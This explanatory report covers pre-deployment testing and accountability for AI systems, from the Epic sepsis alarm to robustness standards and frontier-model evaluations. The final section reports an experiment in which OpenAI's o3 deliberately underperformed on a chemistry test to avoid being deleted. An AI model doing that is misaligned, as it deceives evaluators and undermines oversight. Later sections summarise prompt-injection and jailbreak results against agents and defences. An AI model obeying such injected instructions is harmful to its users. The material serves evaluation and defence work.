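# Testing AI systems for robustness and safety before deployment: standards and accountability

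## What is pre-deployment testing, and what makes someone accountable for it?

Pre-deployment testing means testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system before anyone releases, sells or uses it. The testers, who may work for the developer, a customer or an outside body, check whether the system keeps working when its inputs or surroundings change and whether it can do serious harm. They test narrow tools, such as software that ranks job applicants or spots sick patients, as well as the general-purpose models behind chatbots. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have written rules about these tests. Many of the rules deal mainly with who must run the tests, who may approve a release and who is accountable when the system fails.

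### A hospital alarm that did well in development

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors often spot it late. In 2018 the US software company Epic Systems released the Epic Sepsis Model, which calculates a risk score from a patient's electronic record. When the score passes a threshold, the hospital's software alerts the staff. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

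Epic reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. This is the probability that the model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing at random. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), a study by University of Michigan researchers, reported only 0.63 across 38,455 stays at their own hospital. The model flagged nearly one in five patients, and only 12% of those flagged went on to have sepsis.

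In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap between the tool's claimed and actual accuracy to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated its onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore be credited with finding patients whom doctors had already found. Singh's criticism was that Epic had measured something of little use to a hospital, not that it had miscalculated.

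The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the mix of patients in hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts in the weeks before and after each hospital group's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, although the hospitals held 35% fewer patients. Michigan's nurses complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy, and the patients left on the wards were sicker than usual, so some of the extra alerts may well have been right, but nurses still had to respond to all of them.

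### Model and system, accuracy and robustness, robustness and safety

Epic's model is the formula that turns a record into a score. The system consists of the formula, the threshold, the alert on the screen and the staff who must respond. The system could become a nuisance without any change to the formula.

Chatbots show the same split. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave ten medical scenarios to three chatbot models from 2024. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. The researchers then recruited 1,298 members of the public, and those who used one of the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases. People in the control group, who mostly searched the internet or relied on what they knew, did better. Users left out symptoms, the models misread questions, and users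 did not always accept correct suggestions. Exam-style benchmarks did not predict these failures. Some models scored above 80% on questions about a condition while their users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Newer models may do better, but testers would have to try them with real users to find out.

The usual reference for the other terms is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) takes its definitions from international standards documents. Accuracy is how close results are to the true values. Robustness is a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". Under defined conditions, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment.

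An accuracy figure applies only to the place and period in which it was measured. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, ran Epic's original model at four health systems, where its scores ranged from 0.65 at the worst to 0.84 at the best. That spread is a robustness problem. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to Malcom in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

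Robustness does not guarantee safety. An alarm that missed the same third of sepsis cases in every hospital and every season would be very robust, but patients would die because of the missed cases. Conversely, a tool that shuts down and calls a doctor whenever the data look odd is not robust at its job but may be quite safe. NIST partly combines the two ideas, because it also expects a robust system to keep harm low in unexpected settings. Asking for separate robustness and safety results is still worthwhile.

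### When "before" falls

An AI model usually goes through several deployments. The company's own staff may use it first, sometimes giving it access to internal code and data. A limited release to selected customers or a small share of users often follows, then the public release and later updates. Each step exposes new people to the system, and a test run after that step cannot protect them.

Updates to an existing model are the easiest releases to approve without careful testing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then its flagship model. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too much, a fault known as sycophancy, and OpenAI withdrew it three days later (FXStreet, *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT*, 2025). Before the launch, the company had run an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version while the rest kept the old one.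 So some of the public were using the model while OpenAI was still deciding whether to release it.

*Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI*, a UK cross-government framework, says public bodies should retest a model whenever it changes, including when there is a new version, new data or a change to the surrounding software. This rule is demanding for models that are customised after testing. For example, Epic lets each hospital tune the second version of its sepsis model on local records, so each hospital runs a slightly different model from the one Epic tested.

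### Accountability as a relation

People use "accountability" for almost anything good in an organisation. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrow meaning. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a specific person or body such as a court, a parliament or an auditor. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

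Bovens holds that the last condition, the possibility of consequences, separates being held to account from merely handing over information. The consequences can include a lost career or a blocked decision as well as a fine, and someone other than the forum can impose them. An ombudsman, for example, can expose a failing and leave parliament to act on it. Bovens calls transparency only a prerequisite for accountability, and publishing test results does not make a company accountable if no particular body has the job of examining them.

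Accountability differs from responsibility for a task. A test engineer may be responsible for running a test without ever having to defend the decision to release the system. The UK framework defines accountability as "clear responsibility for AI outcomes and decisions", which includes the actor in Bovens's definition but not the forum. Legal liability is a duty under law to pay compensation or suffer a penalty, and it often overlaps with accountability because courts are one kind of forum. But under strict product liability, a manufacturer can owe damages however carefully it behaved, and its conduct may never be examined. A company can also have to answer to a regulator or a professional body without owing anyone money.

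Accountability mostly operates after the fact, as *An Interactionist View of Accountability* also concludes, but it can still help prevent harm. A forum can examine the decision to release a system before anyone gets hurt. Bovens adds that people who expect to be questioned tend to change what they do beforehand.

Finding the actor can be hard. Epic developed the sepsis model, each hospital chose to switch it on, and the nurses dealt with the alerts. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A forum can hold accountable the whole organisation, its head, every member, or each person according to what they contributed. He thinks the last is the fairest, but holding the organisation accountable spares the forum from working out who did what. EU law divides the duties in advance between the "provider" that develops a system and the "deployer" that uses it.

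### From requirement to consequence

A test can make someone accountable only if seven things are connected. The table shows them for a hypothetical hospital buying a sepsis alarm, using invented figures.

| Link | In the imaginary hospital |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The alarm must warn staff of sepsis in time for them to act |
| Test method | Run it on last year's patient stays, with one fixed definition of sepsis |
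| Acceptance criterion | It catches at least 60% of cases, with at most five false alarms for each true one |
| Evidence | A dated report giving the data, the software version and the results |
| Release decision | The chief medical officer signs, or refuses to |
| Outside check | An assessor independent of both vendor and hospital repeats part of the test |
| Consequence | The hospital switches the alarm off, and the vendor loses the contract |

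In Epic's case, the first mistake was in the requirement. A model that predicts which cases hospitals will bill as sepsis can meet that requirement and still give doctors no new information.

The method matters as much, because changing it can greatly change the score even when the model stays the same. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study of the second version of Epic's sepsis model, reported an area under the curve of 0.86 when each hospital stay was counted once. When every prediction was counted, the figure fell to 0.62, with roughly 24 false alerts for each true one. A vendor allowed to choose the method after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the better score. A developer may also have no test for a risk it knows about. OpenAI admitted that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while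 but had no specific deployment test for it.

Acceptance criteria are often missing. *Accountability of Robust and Reliable AI-Enabled Systems* (Scaramuzza, 2025) describes a European laboratory that ran extensive benchmarks on a chatbot and still did not know when performance was "good enough". There is no universal answer, but *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute, offers two partial ones. Testers can list failures that are unacceptable whatever the average score, and they can compare the system with its previous version, with similar products or with people doing the same job. Even with a clear numerical criterion, a system can pass in one place and fail in another. Wong and colleagues (2026) studied the second version of Epic's alarm at four health systems. At the setting that caught 60% of cases, 13% of its alerts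 were correct in Michigan and 20% to 26% were correct at the other three, so the alarm fails the imaginary hospital's criterion only in Michigan.

Nobody can later reconstruct what the testers knew unless the evidence was recorded. A company also needs to agree on a release criterion in advance, or it will decide based on whichever evidence looks most convincing on the day. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the new GPT-4o "felt" slightly off, but the automated tests and A/B results looked good, and the company launched it. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was giving those results more weight than the testers' impressions, which he called "vibe checks" (Willison, 2025). He is probably right about this case, but letting any tester's unease block a launch would stop a great many launches, so a company has to decide beforehand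 how much such doubts count.

The Michigan researchers provided an outside check on Epic's first model about three years after its release, but it is less clear what consequence followed. They could question and judge, but they had no power to make Epic or other hospitals act. Epic released a better version in 2022, but as of August 2025, by Epic's own count, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old one.

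### Law, standard, framework, policy

A requirement to test an AI system before deployment can come from four kinds of document, which people often confuse. A law binds everyone within its scope, and the state can punish a breach. A technical standard sets out agreed requirements or methods, usually written by a committee of experts, and is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it compulsory. A voluntary framework suggests how to organise the work, generally without setting a pass mark. A company policy is a rule that a firm writes for itself and can change, and outsiders can enforce it only where a law or contract allows them to.

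NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is the best-known framework. The OECD's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), an entry in the intergovernmental body's policy database, lists it as non-binding. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) sorts the work into four functions:

- **Govern** covers roles and rules, and makes executives responsible for decisions about risk.
- **Map** covers the system's purpose and setting, and ends in a first "go/no-go" decision.
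- **Measure** covers testing, before deployment and regularly afterwards, in conditions like those of real use. It calls for reviewers who did not build the system, though they may work for the same company. It also asks organisations to write down the risks they cannot or will not measure.
- **Manage** covers what the organisation does about the results.

The NIST framework addresses most of the chain but leaves the acceptance criterion to the user. An organisation sets its own "risk tolerance" and then shows that the remaining risk falls within it. Two companies could therefore follow the framework and release systems of very different quality. NIST also warns that its list of actions is not a checklist. A supplier that calls its product "NIST-compliant" has told a buyer very little, and the buyer should ask what risk tolerance the supplier set.

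NIST is now revising its AI Risk Management Framework. In July 2025 the White House told the agency, in its AI Action Plan, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The testing provisions hardly depend on those subjects, though the passage on having diverse teams inform risk decisions will probably be removed.

### Who does the testing

In first-party testing, the developer tests its own product. In second-party testing, a customer or user tests it, and in third-party testing, an organisation independent of both does. Epic's published scores came from first-party testing. The Michigan study was second-party because the university's hospital was a customer, though its methods were those of an independent academic check. Customers have good reason to find faults and can test on their own patients, but they see only how the product performs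 in their own setting. Wong and colleagues also note that health systems commonly install such tools without validating them.

A developer's own figures can be accurate. Epic reported 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites for the second version of its model, and the four health systems measured 0.82 to 0.92. But its figures for the first version had proved inaccurate, and a hospital reading the two information sheets could not have told which to believe.

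## How is robustness tested, and what does a pass show?

Before testing a system's robustness, testers need to say what the system should withstand. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, call this statement a robustness claim. It specifies the system or component, the behaviour it must maintain, the change in conditions and the acceptance criterion.

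### Two claims written out

An invented claim for an image classifier, a model that puts a label on a picture, could read:

> Version 3.2 of the road-sign classifier will name the sign correctly in at least 90% of the 10,000 photographs in test set B after testers add Gaussian noise (random speckle) with a standard deviation of 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

One for a bank's chatbot could read:

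> The customer-service assistant (language model M, its filters and its read-only link to account records) will disclose another customer's data in fewer than 1 in 1,000 attacks. In each attack, the attacker can send up to 20 messages and upload one document, but cannot see the assistant's instructions or change its software.

The road-sign claim covers only a model, so it would still be true if a car's camera software spoiled the pictures before the model received them. The bank's claim covers a whole system, so the bank would have to test again after replacing a filter. Each claim also applies only to its stated conditions, since a classifier that works on speckled pictures may fail in fog.

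Testers also have to decide which conditions count as normal. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (2025), from two international standards bodies that publish jointly, gives the example of a speech recogniser for the German spoken in Germany. Its intended domain includes unusual conditions such as background chatter, a cheap microphone and borrowed English words, but excludes Austrian German. A system developed for equal numbers of men and women may also score differently when 80% of the speakers are men. The developer can test on Austrian German without promising that the product works in Austria, and an Austrian buyer would want to know the score.

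### Damaged data and unfamiliar data

The simplest way to test robustness is to damage an ordinary test set and measure how much the system's score drops. Hendrycks and Dietterich, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019), applied 15 kinds of damage to photographs, including noise, blur, fog and image compression, each at five strengths. The tester runs the classifier on the clean and the damaged pictures and calculates the difference between the two scores. Under the ISO/IEC draft, a system counts as robust in this respect if the drop is smaller than a threshold.

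A drop in score can mislead on its own. With a limit of five percentage points, a classifier that falls from 60% to 58% passes and one that falls from 95% to 88% fails, even though the second still scores 30 points higher. A robustness claim therefore needs a minimum score as well as a maximum drop.

With text, the tester can use a version of the test that takes less work. The tester swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adds a random web address to the end of a post, and checks whether the output stays the same. The tester only compares the two outputs, so nobody has to supply correct answers, but a model that gives the same wrong answer both times will pass.

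Damage also comes in combinations, such as rain at night, and the draft requires tests of "meaningful combinations". The number of tests grows quickly. Fifteen kinds of damage make 105 pairs, and with five strengths of each kind there are 2,625 conditions to run. Someone has to choose which ones are meaningful, and the result can depend on that choice.

Testers can also collect new data from another place, population or period instead of damaging existing data. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original collectors' procedure as closely as they could. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new pictures than on the original test set.

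Testing on new data is more realistic than testing on artificially damaged data, but the results are harder to interpret. A second hospital differs from the first in its patients, equipment and record-keeping, so a lower score there reveals a problem but not its cause. The ISO/IEC draft suggests that testers use "minimal pairs" where they can make them. These are two inputs that differ only in the feature under study. Changes over time are even harder to test for because nobody can sample next year's patients, so testers usually develop a model on data up to a certain date and test it on later data. A sepsis alarm that passed such a test in 2019 would not have been tested on patients with COVID-19.

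### Deliberate attacks

Unlike noise or bad weather, attackers try to make the system fail, so a claim of robustness to attacks needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. An attacker with "white-box" access can inspect the model's internal numbers, while one with "black-box" access can only send inputs and look at the outputs.

For image classifiers, researchers usually limit how far the attacker may alter the picture and then measure accuracy under the worst permitted change:

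robust accuracy = (1/n) × Σᵢ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1[ f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ ]

Here f is the classifier, xᵢ is one of n test pictures, yᵢ is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change, and ε is the largest change the threat model permits. The bracket equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, a picture counts as a success only if the classifier gets it right under every permitted change.

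Accuracy under attack can be far lower than ordinary accuracy. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry and colleagues tested a network that labelled 95.2% of small photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 3.5% when an attack shifted each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, a change people hardly notice. A network they trained on attacked pictures was 45.8% accurate under the same attack, but only 87.3% accurate on unaltered photographs. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to report such trade-offs alongside any gain in robustness.

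Testers cannot try every permitted change to a picture, so they use attack software to search for one that causes an error. If the search fails, the picture counts as a success. The measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true value, and it depends on the strength of the attack, since a better attack can lower it. The ISO/IEC draft covers the measurement of adversarial robustness in two sentences. It lists some common attack methods and calls for the error rate at a fixed maximum change, but does not specify the size of that change or how much effort the tester should put in.

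The formula does not apply neatly to chatbots, because an attacker can type anything and so there is no obvious ε. The threat model has to limit other things, such as the number of tries, the time available and the places where the attacker can insert text.

### Broken parts

Systems also fail because something around the model stops working. In fault injection, testers cause such failures on purpose. They can cut off a database, feed in a corrupt record or delay a reply from another service, then check whether the system stops safely, raises an alarm or carries on with bad information.

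*Statement 28*, part of an Australian government standard for AI, requires agencies to inject faults, try incorrect or harmful inputs, and stress the system over an extended period and under extreme conditions. It only recommends adversarial testing. These priorities suit an internal records tool better than a public chatbot, which strangers will attack from the day it launches. The statement sets no pass marks for any of these tests.

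Installing a model can change its answers, because engineers often store its numbers less precisely so that it will run on cheaper hardware. The ISO/IEC draft recommends checking the installed version against the earlier thresholds.

### Proofs and certificates

The methods so far try a limited number of cases, whereas formal verification aims to prove something about every case within stated limits. In the method set out in ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the tester describes the network as a mathematical function, states the requirement as a formula, and runs software that returns a proof, a counterexample or no conclusion.

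A typical requirement is that a network still classifies one photograph of a car as "car" when the photograph is rotated by any angle up to five degrees. A proof that the network meets this requirement covers only that photograph. ISO/IEC calls this a local property. A global property covers all possible inputs, which is practical when each input has a plain meaning, as in a system that keeps aircraft from colliding, but nobody knows how to write an equivalent formula for "all pictures of cars". The standard also notes that formal methods can have trouble with large networks.

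Randomised smoothing gives up some certainty in order to handle bigger ones. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter described it in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). Software makes many copies of a picture, adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each copy, and has the network classify them all. The most common answer becomes the output. If that answer has a probability of at least pA, and the runner-up has a probability of at most pB, then no change to the picture smaller than R can alter the output:

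R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

R is a straight-line distance across all the colour values in the picture. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of these values. A change of 0.64 could move one value by 64% of its range, or every value by 0.17%, which is less than half of one brightness step out of 255. Fog changes a picture by far more than that, so the certificate does not cover fog. In the 2019 experiments, the method certified correct answers for 49% of ImageNet test pictures against changes smaller than 0.5.

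Smoothing also certifies only the voting procedure, so a company that displays the certificate but skips the voting to save money has no guarantee. The software estimates pA and pB from a sample of noisy copies, so the certificate holds only with a stated confidence, which was 99.9% in those experiments.

### What the ISO/IEC documents fix and leave open

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2021), gives background on existing methods, and Part 2 covers formal verification. Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, although ISO/IEC lists the vote on it as closed.

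Part 3 contains the most detailed rules on what makes a test acceptable. The organisation must document the intended domain and the changes the system should withstand, choose representative data, and set thresholds before the assessment and justify them. Once the system is in use, the organisation must regularly collect fresh data and apply the same thresholds. Some popular measures, such as those based on the curvature of a network's outputs, are suitable only for comparing models, not for judging whether a model is robust.

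The draft gives no threshold numbers. Developers should set thresholds at the very start of a project, but those that have not may do so during development, "considering a baseline performance evaluation". A hurried developer can therefore see how well its network does before choosing the pass mark. It must still choose before the formal assessment and write down its reasons, which gives some protection, but not much if nobody outside the company reads them.

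The 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems more broadly. Part 2, an overview that ISO/IEC (2025) published in November 2025, applies an older family of software-testing standards to AI and calls for testers to choose their methods according to the risks. The final draft (ISO/IEC, 2025) lists tests of data quality and of the model, and ways to measure how much of the system the tests have covered.

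The parts that matter most for chatbots have taken longer. A second draft of Part 3, on verification and validation, reached the approval stage at ISO/IEC in February 2026. ISO/IEC registered Part 7, on red-teaming, as a project in April 2025. It still lists Part 8, which will cover generative systems that take and return text, as a new project with a working draft. A company can already follow Part 2 when it tests a chatbot, but it will have to devise the attacks itself.

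### What a clean run of tests shows

Suppose the bank's testers make 300 independent attack attempts and none succeeds. The failure rate could still be above zero. With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate is:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a system passes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is just under 1%. A system with a true failure rate of 1% would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049), so any higher rate is implausible. The bank needs about 3,000 clean attempts to support its claim of fewer than 1 success in 1,000. A claim of one in a million needs about three million, and for the same reason it takes a long time to prove a car safe by driving it. Any failures raise the bound. With three in 300 trials, the observed rate is 1%, but the upper bound is about 2.6%.

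If an attack works 1% of the time and an attacker makes 100 independent tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. So the bank could pass a 300-trial test without a failure and still have a system that such an attacker would probably break. To keep that attacker's chance of success below 5%, the bank would need a failure rate of about 1 in 2,000 per try, and about 5,800 trials without a failure to show it.

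More users make accidents more likely, just as more tries make an attack more likely to succeed. In a service with a million daily conversations, a fault that affects 1% of them affects 10,000 conversations a day. Whoever sets an acceptance criterion should therefore state whether it refers to one try, one attacker or a year of use.

### Trials that are not independent

The formulas assume that each trial is a separate draw from the conditions the system will meet, but test sets often break this assumption. If the 300 attempts are 30 ideas, each worded ten ways that all succeed or all fail together, the bank has about 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is nearly 10% however many more wordings of those ideas it adds.

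A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, which adds randomness to test results. The chatbot developers in Scaramuzza's case study repeated their unit tests because the results were inconsistent. Running one prompt 300 times shows how reliably the system handles that prompt, but almost nothing about other prompts. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose that standards require confidence intervals for safety measurements and make laboratories report how much results vary between runs and between machines. They expect a second laboratory to obtain similar measurements under controlled variation, not identical outputs.

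Published tests of AI agents show that the simple formula can be far off. An agent is a language model that can act through tools such as email or a browser. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and the agent follows them. In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, the testing centre at NIST, reported on an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers repeated each attack 25 times, the share that succeeded at least once rose to 80%. If every attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, that share would have been practically 100%, so some tasks must have been far harder to hijack than others.

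Anthropic's November 2025 figures for Claude Opus 4.5 follow the same pattern. In a benchmark run by the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections succeeded 4.7% of the time with one try, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the tries were independent, a 4.7% success rate would rise to 38% with ten tries and 99% with a hundred. The actual rates were lower, but a buyer who read only the one-try figure would still badly underestimate the risk from repeated attempts. Developers should publish results for several numbers of tries, as Anthropic did, because nobody can calculate the later figures from the first.

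### Attackers who adapt

A fixed list of attacks becomes outdated once attackers know the defence. In the same tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers then developed new attacks against the same unchanged agent, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found the same weakness across the field. They tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its own rules). Most of the defences' inventors had reported attack success rates close to zero. The researchers tailored their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The inventors' figures were presumably accurate for the attacks they had tried, but did not show how well the defences would withstand attacks designed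 to defeat them.

Public competitions get closer to real conditions, because many people attack at once and learn as they go. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on one in which participants made 1.8 million prompt-injection attempts against 22 agents in 44 scenarios. Only about 3% of the attempts, or more than 60,000, made an agent break its policy, for example by handing over private data. But when the researchers turned the successful attacks into a benchmark, nearly all the agents they tested broke their policies in most of the scenarios within 10 to 100 tries. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

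The 3/n rule has no firm meaning against opponents like these, because there is no fixed failure rate to estimate. One attacker may need a thousand tries to find a working prompt, but anyone who copies it then needs only one. Testers can more honestly report the effort they made and its results, for example that ten experienced red-teamers with full knowledge of the defences worked for four weeks and extracted customer data twice. A buyer can compare that effort with what a real criminal might put in. Such a report is less satisfying than a percentage and goes out of date as attackers improve, but it doesn't imply more precision than the test had.

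### From a test to an audit

After a test, somebody still has to judge whether the result supports the claim. Owotogbe and colleagues call this judgement a robustness audit and tried to work out what it should include. They searched for academic work published since 2019, found 2,890 records and kept 74. From these they derived 43 requirements for audits, then asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. Of the 5,504 ratings, 81.2% were "agree" or "strongly agree".

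Many of the requirements cover matters that a score leaves out. The auditor should state what the audit excludes, who chose and paid the auditor, and how any lack of access limits the conclusion. The auditor should also test again after a fix. Two practitioners noticed that the list had no specific requirement for outside dependencies, such as a model that the company rents from another firm, so the researchers added a 44th requirement. Under it, auditors should identify these components, consider what would happen if they failed or changed, and say what they could not inspect. No practitioner has rated this requirement, because it was added after the survey.

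The 81.2% is weaker support than it looks. The researchers invited 1,720 people and 143 replied. Of the 128 whose answers they kept, 57% were aged 18 to 24, and about four in five had no experience of assessing or auditing robustness, or less than three years of it. Most of the statements are also hard to oppose, such as the statement that an audit should check the quality of its data. The literature search was also biased, because it accepted only records that mentioned both practitioners and interviews or surveys, and much technical work on robustness mentions neither.

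Above all, nobody has tried the requirements in a real audit. The researchers acknowledge this and say they don't know whether two auditors using the list would reach similar conclusions. For now it is a sensible checklist for planning an audit, but ticking all 44 items does not show that a company's audits catch more faults.

### Should standards fix the pass mark?

Owotogbe and colleagues argue that standards should specify how a company supports a robustness claim but let the tests and thresholds vary with context. A standard would set common terms, minimum evidence, rules on access and reporting, and when to retest. A company that departed from the usual method would have to justify the departure.

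The best argument for this view is that the same error rate has very different consequences in different uses. Bisconti and Galisai point out that a rate of missed cases tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. A single figure for all AI systems would be too strict for moderation and too lax for diagnosis. The meaning of a figure also depends on how testers count, as the second Epic sepsis model showed. And if the pass mark is public, developers can train a model to resist only the attacks on the official list.

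The argument for fixed pass marks is that when thresholds are left to context, the developer often sets them, and the developer wants to sell the product. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of robustness, which leaves developers the same freedom unless someone supplies figures. A fixed mark lets buyers compare products and lets a regulator reject one without first winning an argument about methodology. It also saves small developers from having to invent a number. China has set fixed marks for some generative AI services.

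Owotogbe and colleagues partly accept the point. One of their requirements is that auditors judge similar claims by the same measures and the same rules on what is acceptable. In the survey, 83% agreed with a short version that called for standardised metrics, but 11% disagreed, the most for any item. Practitioners wanted comparable results but were wary of having to use identical methods everywhere. One warned against "over-burdening low risk systems".

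Bisconti and Galisai propose a better arrangement, in which general standards would define the families of tests and a separate profile for each sector would set the numerical limits. A profile for hospital triage, for instance, could set the minimum share of sick patients that a model must identify and of healthy patients it must clear. A rail profile could use the same tests with quite different limits. This would leave the limits to people who understand the harm rather than to the vendor.

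Fixed numerical thresholds work best where the danger is well understood and nobody is trying to cause it, as with misread road signs in fog or missed sepsis cases. They work less well for prompt injection, because a 99% score against last year's attacks may mean very little this year. A standard for prompt injection would do better to fix the test conditions: how much access the attackers get, how long they have, whether they may adapt to the defences, and who chooses the attackers. Owotogbe and colleagues and the ISO/IEC draft both call for thresholds to be justified in writing, but this is useful only if someone other than the developer can reject the justification.

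## How are the most capable models tested before release, and can the results be trusted?

Developers test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, for dangerous abilities as well as for robustness. They want to know, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a company's network. A high score on these tests indicates a dangerous ability, so a developer that wants to release quickly has little reason to help the model do well.

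A full evaluation has seven steps. The developer identifies a threat, sets a capability threshold, draws out the model's best performance, measures it, tests the safeguards, tests the model's own behavior, and then decides who may use the model.

### Threats and thresholds

A threat has to be specific enough to test. "Someone with a science degree makes and releases a known germ" is specific enough, because testers can list the steps and try the model on each one, while "biology" is too broad. The threshold is the level of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. Companies publish their thresholds in safety frameworks, which some laws now require. They revise the frameworks often, so the table gives dates.

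| Threat | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (2026) | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | First threshold: significant help for people with basic technical training to make known weapons. Second: help for expert-backed teams to make new and far worse ones | "High": meaningful help for novices to make known weapons. "Critical": an expert could make a highly dangerous new one | Enough help for people with low to medium resources to add harm on a severe scale |
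| Hacking | Tested separately from the policy's thresholds | "High": automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and use of serious flaws | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add harm on a severe scale |
| AI research | Fully automates, or dramatically speeds up, the work of large top research teams | "High": like giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Speeds up AI progress well beyond past rates, or fully automates a Google AI team's work |

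Under OpenAI's two levels, a model that reaches "High" needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

All three companies define their thresholds in words rather than test scores, so someone has to judge whether a set of scores amounts to "significant help". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, examined how Anthropic made this judgment for Claude Mythos 5.2, its strongest model, in November 2026. His source was the system card, the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards. He thinks the company gathers a lot of data and then decides by intuition, usually well. He agreed that the model had not reached the second biology threshold, but complained that nobody outside the company could tell what score would have counted as reaching it.

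Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 did not cross the threshold for AI research, but Mowshowitz thought it did. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had just estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Both opinions fit within that range, which is a weakness in a rule meant to trigger stronger safeguards.

### Getting the model to do its best

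Testers call the third step elicitation. They give the model good tools, clear instructions, plenty of computing time and many attempts. They often use a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, because criminals will look for ways around refusals and may spend months on it. Anthropic, for example, gives its outside hacking testers models with reduced safeguards (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

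Testers who fail to draw out a model's full abilities get a low score and may wrongly conclude that the model is safe. A model can also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. They gave OpenAI's o3 model a chemistry test along with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out all the correct answers, then submitted answers that earned a failing score. Because the experimenters planted the note, the result shows that sandbagging is possible, but not that it is common.

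### Measuring a dangerous ability

The cheapest way to test a model is with an automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that software can mark. In hacking tests the usual task is "capture the flag", in which the model must break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden string of characters. Methods vary between laboratories. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a draft that the US standards institute released for comment in early 2026, said consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge".

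Singapore AISI advises testers to record how far an agent gets in a task with many stages, as well as whether it finishes. This matters for dangerous abilities because a model that completes nine of the ten stages of an attack fails a pass/fail test, even though a human accomplice could complete the tenth.

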